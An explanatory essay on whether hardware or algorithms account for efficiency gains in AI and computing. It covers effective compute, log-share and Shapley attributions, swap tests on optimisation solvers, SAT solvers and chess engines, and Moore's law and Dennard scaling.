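# Hardware or Algorithms: What Has Made AI Systems More Efficient

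## Computing power, specialised hardware and algorithms: how an efficiency gain is divided

Computing efficiency is how much useful output a computer delivers for a given amount of a resource such as arithmetic, energy, money or time. In artificial intelligence (AI) it has risen very fast. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). The photographs and the accuracy target were the same in both years, so the saving must have come from the machines, the programs or the market for computing.

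An efficiency gain has three main possible sources. Chips may have become cheaper and faster in general, so that a dollar buys more arithmetic of any kind. Engineers may have designed chips for the particular task. Or researchers may have found algorithms (step-by-step methods of calculation) that reach the same result with less arithmetic.

There is evidence that computing power, specialised hardware and algorithms have each contributed to the gains. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) credited growth in computing power with most of the improvement in text-predicting programs up to 2023, though that growth includes extra chips bought with bigger budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that specialised features of AI chips raised the computation available per dollar by up to a factor of ten. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片* (2026), in the Taiwanese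 newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent gains, with the same computing resources or fewer. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people divide up different totals or use different rules to divide the same total.

### Chips, training and FLOP

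A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. FLOP measure an amount of arithmetic, and FLOP per second measure the speed at which it is done.

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer and can run any program. Most CPUs also have SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) extends this idea to thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has circuits that an engineer can reconfigure after the chip leaves the factory, while an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its function fixed at manufacture. Specialisation of this kind usually saves energy and chip area, because less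 of the chip is needed to fetch and interpret instructions. It also reduces flexibility, and an ASIC may be useless if the algorithm changes.

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are large networks of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the trained model is called inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers train a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model. One of these is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, the model's average error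 at predicting text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so any efficiency figure based on loss leaves out whatever that stage adds.

Training compute, the total FLOP used in training, is rarely made public, so researchers estimate it. One method for language models uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. A model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

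Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reached. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) often assumed a fraction of 0.3 when they had no better figure. If the true fraction for some model was 0.45, their estimate of its compute is a third too low, and they will have attributed the effect of the missing compute to a better algorithm.

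### Efficiency per FLOP, per joule, per dollar and per second

An efficient system might save time, arithmetic, money or energy, among other things, and a change that saves one can waste another. Suppose a training job needs 100 hours on one chip. An engineer splits it over 20 chips, which spend part of their time waiting for one another, and the job finishes in 8 hours. Result per second improves 12.5-fold, while result per FLOP is unchanged because the arithmetic is the same. But the engineer now pays for 160 chip-hours instead of 100, so result per dollar is worse by a factor of 1.6. Result per joule is also worse, because waiting chips still draw power.

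The same conflict arises in chip design. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes two ratios for judging a new chip on a given algorithm. The first is the runtime on the best existing digital hardware divided by the runtime on the new chip, and the second is the same ratio for energy. The paper keeps them separate because designers can often trade one off against the other. As a stricter test, it suggests requiring both ratios to exceed one.

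FLOP are the most popular denominator in AI research, but they don't fully measure the resources used. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives two reasons. Chips waiting for data take up time and cost money but perform no FLOP. And a training run in an 8-bit number format uses less hardware than a run with the same FLOP count in a 16-bit format, because shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply. What FLOP counts leave out can make a large difference in practice. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

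*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares savings in FLOP with savings in dollars. The FLOP needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, fell 10-fold over about four years. In DawnBench, a public contest, the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy fell 184-fold in less than one year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The dollar figure reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip as well as better algorithms. It therefore can't isolate the effect of algorithms, but it is much closer to what a buyer cares about.

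Even an efficiency gain measured only in FLOP can combine changes that partly offset each other. Hernandez and Brown calculated that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, needed 4.3 times fewer FLOP in training to reach the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet. It needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many FLOP.

### The effective-compute identity

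Researchers need a common unit to compare gains from chips with gains from algorithms. The usual one is based on the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one. If an innovation halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, its compute-equivalent gain is 2.

Pilz and colleagues set out the chain from money to performance as two functions. Hardware price-performance turns dollars into FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency turns FLOP into performance. So performance is p = f(h × i), where i is the spending in dollars, h is FLOP per dollar and f is the curve relating compute to performance. Now bring in a better algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of g. By definition it does with any budget what the old one did with g times as much, so performance becomes p = f(g × h × i), with the old curve f unchanged.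 The quantity in brackets is effective compute:

**effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

The units are consistent because dollars times FLOP per dollar gives FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency is a number without units, equal to 1 for whichever method is the reference.

The identity separates two things that people often call "more compute". Buying more chips increases scale, which raises total computing power without improving efficiency, while getting better chips for the same money improves efficiency. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a figure that combines both effects.

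The identity has no separate term for specialised hardware. FLOP per dollar includes the gains from specialised hardware along with those from every general improvement in chip-making, and separating the two requires measurements on the chips themselves.

The boundary between hardware and algorithms is also blurry. As chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them, programmers have to work hard just to keep the same fraction of peak speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that utilisation then stays flat while models get bigger, so an observer records growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, even though the growth took a lot of software work.

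In most AI studies, "algorithmic efficiency" means whatever gain remains after accounting for compute, including gains from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model changes in small training runs and found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model changes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a version of the identity in reverse, dividing the yearly fall in the price of running freely downloadable models by the fall in hardware prices and attributing the remaining factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. That factor also includes any other savings the division did not remove.

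Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, does not fully fit the definition of effective compute. It can cut training compute thirty-fold or more, but only because someone has already trained the large model, whose FLOP the usual count leaves out. A true increase in effective compute should both reduce the compute needed for an existing capability and let a developer reach a higher capability with the same compute. The research group Epoch AI notes that distillation does only the first.

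### Turning factors into shares

The three factors multiply, so it makes no sense to express each as a percentage of their sum. Their logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total gain, so a factor's log share is its logarithm divided by that total.

In an invented example, a laboratory's spending grows 3× over one year, FLOP per dollar grows 1.4× and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. Effective compute therefore grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6×, and the log share of algorithms is log 3 / log 12.6, or about 43%. If the aim is only to explain why each dollar buys more effective compute, spending is left out. The total is then 1.4 × 3 = 4.2×, and the log share of algorithms is log 3 / log 4.2, or about 77%.

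| Factor | Growth | Share of 12.6× | Share of 4.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3× | 43% | left out |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.4× | 13% | 23% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 43% | 77% |

Both columns describe the same laboratory in the same year and differ only in the question asked. The hardware and algorithm figures are close to published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes about 1.3× a year for hardware and about 3× for algorithms.

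The share credited to algorithms can vary just as widely in real data. Hernandez and Brown combined a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold algorithmic gain, for a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They then split the compute growth into better hardware, which they assumed followed Moore's law (a doubling every two years), and more money and more chips in parallel. Six years of Moore's law gives a factor of 8, which leaves about 37,500 for money and parallel chips. On a log scale, algorithms account for 20% of the total gain, or 61% if money and parallel chips are excluded. Either share could be reported honestly, but they are not very solid, since the hardware factor is an assumption and Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low.

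A log share is also easy to misread as a share of the final efficiency. In the invented example, algorithms have a 77% log share of the 4.2× gain, but removing them would leave 1.4×, which is a third of the final efficiency rather than 23%.

### When the credit depends on the order

Log shares work cleanly when the gain from each factor doesn't depend on the others. With AI algorithms, it often does. The best-known case is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the two at different sizes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage in these experiments was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

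Suppose a laboratory starts with an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and ends with a Transformer at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. It has changed the design and used 30 times as much compute. Measured against the LSTM, effective compute has grown by a factor of 30 × 26 = 780. How much of that gain came from the algorithm?

If the laboratory switches design first, it gains 6.3× from the switch and then the remaining 124× from the extra compute. If it adds the compute first, it gains 30× from the compute and then 26× from the switch. Both accounts are correct and give a total of 780×, but the algorithm's share of the gain on a log scale is 28% in the first and 49% in the second.

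The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, settles this by averaging over all the possible orders. Write v for the logarithm of effective compute relative to the start, T for the Transformer and C for the extra compute. With two changes the credit to the Transformer is

credit(T) = ½ × [v(T) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(T and C) − v(C)]

which here is ½ × log 6.3 + ½ × log 26, equivalent to a factor of 12.8.

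| Order of changes | Credit to the Transformer | Credit to 30 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer first | 6.3× (28%) | 124× (72%) |
| Compute first | 26× (49%) | 30× (51%) |
| Shapley value | 12.8× (38%) | 61× (62%) |

With three changes there are six orders to average, and Erdil and Besiroglu averaged them for algorithms, compute and data in image classification. Under this rule, the credits always add up to the whole, and two changes that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit. When the factors don't interact, as in the 12.6× example, every order gives the same answer on a log scale, so the Shapley value is the log share.

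Still, the average is a convention. The Transformer's advantage is about four times larger at the bigger scale, and that extra factor of four exists only if the laboratory both adopts the Transformer and scales up, so it isn't obvious that either change should get the credit for it. The Shapley value splits the factor evenly in logarithms, which is fair only in the sense that each change gets an equal share. The ambiguity can be worse than in this example. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some innovations have a negative benefit at small scales. If such an innovation is counted before the increase in scale, it gets negative credit, even though it may be indispensable later.

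The share attributed to algorithms also depends on the starting point. Between AlexNet and a later network, ResNeXt-101, Erdil and Besiroglu's method attributes 71% of the improvement in accuracy to algorithms, compared with 25% between ResNeXt-101 and its successor, BiT-L.

The division also depends on the scale on which the researcher measures the result. Ho and colleagues estimated that from 2014 to 2023 better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for 42% of the combined gain. They also computed Shapley values on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Equal multiples of compute do not bring equal improvements in perplexity, and in their summary of that analysis, algorithms account for between 5% and 40% of the improvement.

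## Tests that swap old and new programs between old and new computers

A log share is accurate only if the factors used to calculate it are accurate, and Hernandez and Brown had to assume their hardware factor. A swap test measures that factor by running an old program and a new one on both an old computer and a new one, with the same problems each time. Comparing the old program's results on the two computers shows the gain from better hardware alone, and comparing the two programs on the old computer shows the gain from better algorithms alone.

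The full design has four runs, because each program also has to run on the computer of its own time. Suppose the old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old computer and 50 on the new one, while the new program takes 100 seconds on the old computer and 5 on the new one. The new computer is then 20 times faster with either program, and the new program is 10 times faster on either computer, so the order of the changes makes no difference. If the new program took only 1 second on the new computer, the new computer would be 20 times faster with the old program but 100 times faster with the new one. It would again be unclear how to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms, but the four runs would show how much of the speedup depends on having both.

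These tests need a fixed task with a clear test for right answers, old code that still runs, an old computer that still works, and a new program small enough to fit on it. The last condition rules out most modern AI, since no desktop computer from the 1990s could hold a current language model in memory. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older fields, mainly optimisation, logic and chess.

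### Linear programming and the 43-million-fold gain

A linear program is a problem of finding values for a set of variables that make a total, such as a factory's costs, as small as possible while meeting a list of constraints. The total has to be a weighted sum of the variables, and each constraint has to be a limit on such a sum. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must also be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

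The most famous figure in this area comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert at the Zuse Institute Berlin. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published it in December 2010 in *Designing a Digital Future*. Grötschel's example was a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms. The council concluded that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had.

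The 43,000 figure seems to come from half of a swap test. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes how Robert Bixby ran old and new versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 with a planning model of about 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a total speed-up of about 43,500. Bixby co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its rival Gurobi, so he knows the programs well but isn't a neutral judge of them.

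The other half of the test, with a 1988 computer, was probably calculated rather than run, since it would have taken 82 years (29.8 days multiplied by 1,000). The factor of 1,000 is reasonable as a general trend, because the National Academies also give a roughly 1,000-fold rise in processor performance between 1988 and 2004. But a particular solver might have gained more or less than this from the newer processors.

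Bixby also notes that the algorithm in this example was the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The 43,500-fold gain therefore came from better ways of carrying out an old method. This counts as algorithmic progress, though not the kind most people imagine when they hear that algorithms beat Moore's law.

Results from one model can be badly unrepresentative. Slides from a 2009 talk by the Zuse Institute (ZIB, 2009) list solution times for a different planning model: over 40 hours with the 1988 version of CPLEX, 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version. Solving the model became more than 130 times faster in the first six years and 1.5 times faster in the next ten. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) criticised the council for drawing a general conclusion from linear solvers alone.

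In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) tested a whole set of linear programs, running three algorithms on each and keeping the fastest time. Between 1988 and 2004, the solver improved by a factor of about 3,300 on average, while machines improved by a factor of about 1,600. The algorithmic gain in Grötschel's example is about 13 times this average. The log share of algorithms differs much less, at 61% in Grötschel's example and 52% in Bixby's results.

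This surprised the field. Bixby writes that in the 1980s people generally believed linear programming codes were mature and that only faster machines would help.

### Mixed-integer programs and the effect of time limits

Solvers for mixed-integer programs usually begin by ignoring the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers. They solve the resulting linear program, pick one of those variables that came out fractional, and split the problem into two branches. In one branch the variable can be at most the whole number just below its fractional value, and in the other it must be at least the whole number just above. Repeating this produces a tree of smaller problems, and most algorithmic progress has come from finding ways to keep the tree small.

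Bixby's 2015 slides compare versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real-world problems and give a total speed-up of 29,530 times. Large jumps came in 1994, when a method called dual simplex matured, and in 1998, when the developers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes the 1998 jump as an almost tenfold gain from one version to the next. Ralph Gomory had published a cutting-plane algorithm in 1957, so the jump came about forty years after the idea's discovery, when programmers put it into a commercial product.

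Other evidence makes progress look smoother. With hardware held fixed, Hernandez and Brown found that solving speed on 1,892 mixed-integer problems doubled every 13 months over 21 years, which compounds to a gain of almost 700,000 times. They attribute the smoothness partly to averaging over many problems of different difficulty. An improvement that greatly speeds up a few problems but not the rest moves the average only a little.

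The total depends heavily on how it is calculated, though. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, summarise a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the same 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX as Bixby's tests, with the same time limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. Lodi's average speed-up was 67.9, while Bixby's was 29,530, more than 400 times as large.

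The time limit probably explains much of this. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems before time ran out. If it would have needed 100 days for a problem that the 2007 version solves in 10 seconds, the true speed-up is 864,000-fold, but a test that stops the old version after 30,000 seconds records only 3,000-fold. Bixby's total appears to multiply the gains between successive versions, and those comparisons should include fewer problems that only one of the two versions solves in time. Neither number is simply wrong, because the speed-up over a program that never finishes has no definite value.

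Estimates of the hardware factor are just as fragile. Bixby estimates that 2015 software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a 2015 machine. Combined with his estimate of a 1.1-million-fold algorithmic gain, this implies that machines became about 2,750 times faster. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar algorithmic gain for solvers, 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, but takes a hardware gain of about 570,000-fold from a separate source, for a combined speed-up of 450 billion. On those figures, new software on the old machine would run at nearly the same speed as old software on the new one. The two algorithmic estimates are fairly close, but the hardware estimates differ 200-fold, which is a good reason to time the solver itself on an old computer.

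### Separate factors for 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues ran an old version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern 3.6 GHz Intel i7. On 33 linear programs, the new machine was 21 times faster on average, with a range of 16 to 47. They also timed a part of CPLEX for network-flow problems that seems not to have changed in twenty years, since the old and new versions took the same number of steps. On this test, the new machine was 20 times faster. The advantage halved when other programs kept the machine busy, so even a direct measurement of hardware depends on the test conditions.

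To measure the gains from algorithms, they compared old and new solvers on the modern machine. A solver's speed varies a lot from problem to problem, so for each problem they took the best time from any of the leading solvers of about 2001 and the best from any of those of 2020. On problems that both generations could finish within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times for mixed-integer programs. Multiplying these by the 20-fold gain from hardware gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

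| Test | Hardware | Algorithms | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's one model, 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 61% |
| Bixby, linear programs, 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 52% |
| Koch and colleagues, linear programs, 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |

The shares are similar across the table, but all the gains slowed over time. Bixby's machines sped up by about 59% a year, and those of Koch and colleagues by about 16%. Hardware gains slowed in large part because chip-makers turned to improvements that old programs can't use. A 32-bit program can't address more than 4 gigabytes of memory, and a program written for one processor core gains almost no speed from seven more.

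This also affects the algorithm column. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while the old ones mostly used one, and the best time counted. Some of the 50-fold gain therefore needed both a multi-core chip and a program rewritten to exploit it, but the method credits all of it to algorithms. Running the new solvers on the Pentium III might have shown how much of the gain depended on the newer chip, but modern 64-bit solvers don't run on that machine.

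Even so, an average of 50 leaves out the result Koch and colleagues consider most impressive. Of 240 problems in a standard benchmark set, the old solvers could not solve 149 within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers solved those in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues refused to divide a day by 104 seconds and report an 830-fold speed-up, because they could have produced almost any number by changing the rules. For example, the average speed-up on the benchmark was 37 with a one-hour time limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

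A faster machine would have helped the old solvers with very few additional problems, because only 14 took them between 2 and 24 hours, a twelvefold range in computation. Better algorithms can make more problems solvable by shrinking the search. On one problem, the old solver on the old machine worked through a tree of 28,354 subproblems in over 32 hours, while a new solver on the new machine needed only the first subproblem and finished in under 3 seconds. The speed-up was almost 44,000-fold on that problem but only 33-fold on another in the same comparison.

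Developers have spent years tuning their products on these benchmark problems, which biases the results in favor of new solvers. There is also a bias the other way, because people tend to write down only models that existing solvers can handle, so the collections contain few of the problems that were hopeless at the time. Five problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote.

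Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs as of 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use GPUs more effectively for linear programs, and estimates that hardware and algorithms together have produced a thousandfold to millionfold gain since the early 2000s. The thousandfold average that Koch and colleagues found is at the bottom of that range.

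### The time leap challenge for logic solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran all four combinations of old and new solvers on old and new computers. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true, or showing that no such values exist. They compared a group of new solvers on an old computer with a group of old solvers on a new computer.

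The old computer was a 1999 machine with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one was a 2019 server with Intel Xeon processors. The old solvers dated from 1996, 2001 and 2003, and the new ones from 2016 and 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Fichte and colleagues chose problems hard enough to challenge new solvers but not hopeless for old ones.

Getting the old programs to run was a large part of the work, and Fichte and colleagues compare it to digging through a burnt library. The source code of the solver siege seems to be lost, but a ready-to-run copy survived. Another well-known solver, BerkMin, also survived in that form but would not start on any recent version of Linux. The test could therefore include only old solvers that somebody happened to preserve.

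| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average of three | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

On average, each new program on the old computer solved 94 problems, while each old program on the new computer solved 80. If a problem counts as solved when any program in the group solves it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

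The other two combinations show how strongly hardware and algorithms reinforce each other. If a problem counts as solved when any team member solves it, better hardware alone adds 37 to the original 87 solved problems, and so do better algorithms alone. Together they add 111, so 37 of the extra problems, a third of the gain, come from combining the two. The Shapley value would credit each with 55.5 problems. The real gain may be larger, because the best combination left only two problems unsolved.

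The result also depends heavily on which old solvers are used. Early SAT solvers guessed values one at a time and backtracked when they hit a contradiction. In the late 1990s, new solvers began to identify which guesses had caused the contradiction and add a rule against repeating them. All three old solvers in the comparison already did this. Fichte and colleagues tested some earlier programs separately, and the best of these solved only 19 problems on the 2019 computer, while the 2016 solver Glucose solved 106 on the 1999 computer. If the comparison had used solvers from a few years earlier, algorithms would have come out far ahead of hardware instead of nearly even with it.

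Hardware helped some programs far more than others. On the new computer, siege solved 93 problems instead of 37, but Grasp, the 1996 solver, solved only 76 instead of 73. These results are counts of solved problems, not speed-ups, so they can't be used directly in the effective-compute identity, but they do show that neither hardware nor algorithms had a negligible effect.

### Chess engines and programs tuned to their hardware

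The Elo rating measures how well a chess player plays, and it rises or falls with the player's results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points. Michael Hippke looked at how well a modern engine (a chess-playing program) plays with the computing power of the past.

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which used chips designed for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that the modern engine Stockfish reaches the same level on an Intel 486 running at 100 MHz, an ordinary processor from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, reports that Stockfish 8 plays at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and still reaches about 3,000 with the computation available to a 300 MHz Pentium II, a typical chip of 1997. Hippke puts the advantage from better algorithms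 at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power.

The opposite test, an old engine on a modern computer, is harder to find in public records. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke searched a well-known rating list. The top entry was Stockfish 14, at 3,745 Elo on a fast Intel i7. Fritz 5.32, an engine from 1997, was also listed, but its rating came from a 90 MHz Pentium. The gap between the two ratings reflects both better hardware and better algorithms, and no entry on the list pairs an old engine with a modern computer.

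Elo points are also harder to divide between hardware and algorithms than speed-ups are. The stronger an engine already is, the fewer points it gains from doubling its speed, so the points that hardware seems to contribute depend on where the comparison starts. Hippke's translation into years and orders of magnitude avoids this problem because it measures how much computation the newer program needs to play at a fixed strength.

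Another difficulty with running new programs on old machines is that programmers write for the computers they have. Processor speeds have grown much faster than memory speeds, so a modern program may do a lot of extra calculation to avoid fetching data, which wastes time on an old chip. MapleSat19, which had won a major solver competition in 2019, solved only 77 problems on the 1999 computer, 29 fewer than the older Glucose, but was the best of all the solvers on the 2019 computer. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but named tuning towards modern hardware as a possible cause.

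Chess engines that use neural networks evaluate each position with a large number of multiplications, which suits SIMD instructions and GPUs. Hippke found that they lose more than classical engines do on slower hardware. Testing a neural engine on an old computer would therefore make algorithmic progress look smaller than it is for anyone with a modern computer. Testing an old program on a modern computer would tend to understate hardware progress, because the program leaves most of the chip idle. Both tests tend to miss the gain that comes only when the program and computer suit each other.

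### How typical solvers and chess are

Solvers and chess have been studied partly because progress there was fast and well recorded, so they may not represent computing as a whole. In *Algorithm Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) collected records for SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, algorithms had typically contributed between half as much to progress as hardware and about the same amount. Improvement looked fairly smooth on a scale of years, though the data were noisy. In a later review of such studies, Ho and colleagues found that algorithmic progress often has the same effect as doubling the available computing power every one to two years.

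Six domains are still a small sample. Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and collected 113 families of algorithms, where a family contains every known method for the same problem. They ran no programs. They took the theoretical number of steps that each algorithm needs in the worst case for a problem of size n, and compared the first algorithm in the family with the best one:

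**improvement = steps of the old algorithm at size n ÷ steps of the new algorithm at size n**

They turned this into a yearly rate and compared it with a standard benchmark of processor performance.

The maximum subarray problem shows how this works. The task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Better ones needed n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that needs only about n. The total improvement is a factor of n², which is a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. A faster processor would give roughly the same factor for both lists. This progress took five years, and there has been no improvement of this kind since, because every method has to read the whole list at least once.

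Most families did much less well. Nearly half showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced a method whose steps grow exponentially with n. The results also depended heavily on problem size:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
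| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family outpaces hardware only for problem sizes above about a trillion. So algorithms have not outpaced Moore's law for most problems at most practical sizes, though they have done so by a very large margin for a minority of problems.

In tests on real solvers, the speedup also depended on the problem's size and difficulty. Koch and colleagues cite an early study of CPLEX in which linear programs ran 2.3 times faster on average between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times faster if they had over 500,000 constraints. Mixed-integer programs ran about 12 times faster on average between 1997 and 2002, but 528 times faster if they had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

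Counting theoretical steps ignores constant factors. A new algorithm might need n steps instead of n², but each step could take a thousand times more work. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps, and found almost no systematic difference. But some theoretically fast methods for multiplying matrices have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented them.

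A more serious limitation is that worst-case theory misses much of what the swap tests found. Koch and colleagues saw little theoretical progress in linear programming after 2001, yet linear programming solvers became nine times faster. Sherry and Thompson also count a change from one exponential method to another as no effective improvement, and the learning SAT solvers were such a change. Sherry and Thompson's figures therefore probably understate practical progress on problems where typical cases are much easier than the worst one. The figures are better evidence that progress is uneven and often comes in a few large steps.

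Their survey covers only exact algorithms. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) asked how much more can be gained by accepting a small error. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. A well-known approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

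Gains like this are rare. Of the 118 problems that Li and colleagues studied, about 20% had benefited substantially from approximation. The share that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps proportional to n rose from 35% to 43%, which matters most for very large datasets. But in their calculations for particular problem sizes and error limits, approximation gave no noticeable speed-up for 85–90% of problems. Nearly all the gains were either negligible or enormous.

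Approximation also changes the task, which a swap test must hold fixed, because the faster program returns a slightly worse answer. For a fair comparison, researchers have to state how much error is acceptable before they count the saving.

Neural networks also give approximate answers. Li and colleagues argue that if few traditional problems have fast approximate algorithms with guarantees, many of the functions that networks learn will probably lack guarantees too. That seems right, but programs without guarantees can still get faster. SAT solvers have no useful worst-case guarantee on their running time, yet they improved enough in twenty years that new solvers on a computer from 1999 matched old solvers on new hardware.

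## Chip measurements: smaller transistors versus designs matched to the task

A swap test measures each computer as a whole. Koch and colleagues' newer machine ran an unchanged solver about 20 times faster than the old one, but it had both smaller transistors and a different internal design, and the timings don't show how much each contributed. Researchers can roughly separate the two effects by using measurements of the chips themselves. Manufacturers usually publish a chip's size, speed and power draw, so researchers can estimate the performance expected from better manufacturing alone and compare it with the chip's actual performance.

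### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern processor contains billions of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, and the industry kept close to that pace for decades. This trend, known as Moore's law, concerns only how many transistors fit on a chip. Smaller transistors also made chips faster without making them hotter, a pattern that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974.

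The power a transistor uses for switching is given by a simple formula:

**power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency**

Capacitance is the charge a transistor has to move per volt, and clock frequency is the number of steps the chip takes per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by 30%. Its capacitance also falls by 30%, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying capacitance, voltage squared and frequency gives 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, so each transistor uses about half its former power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip draws about the same power as before while running 40% faster.

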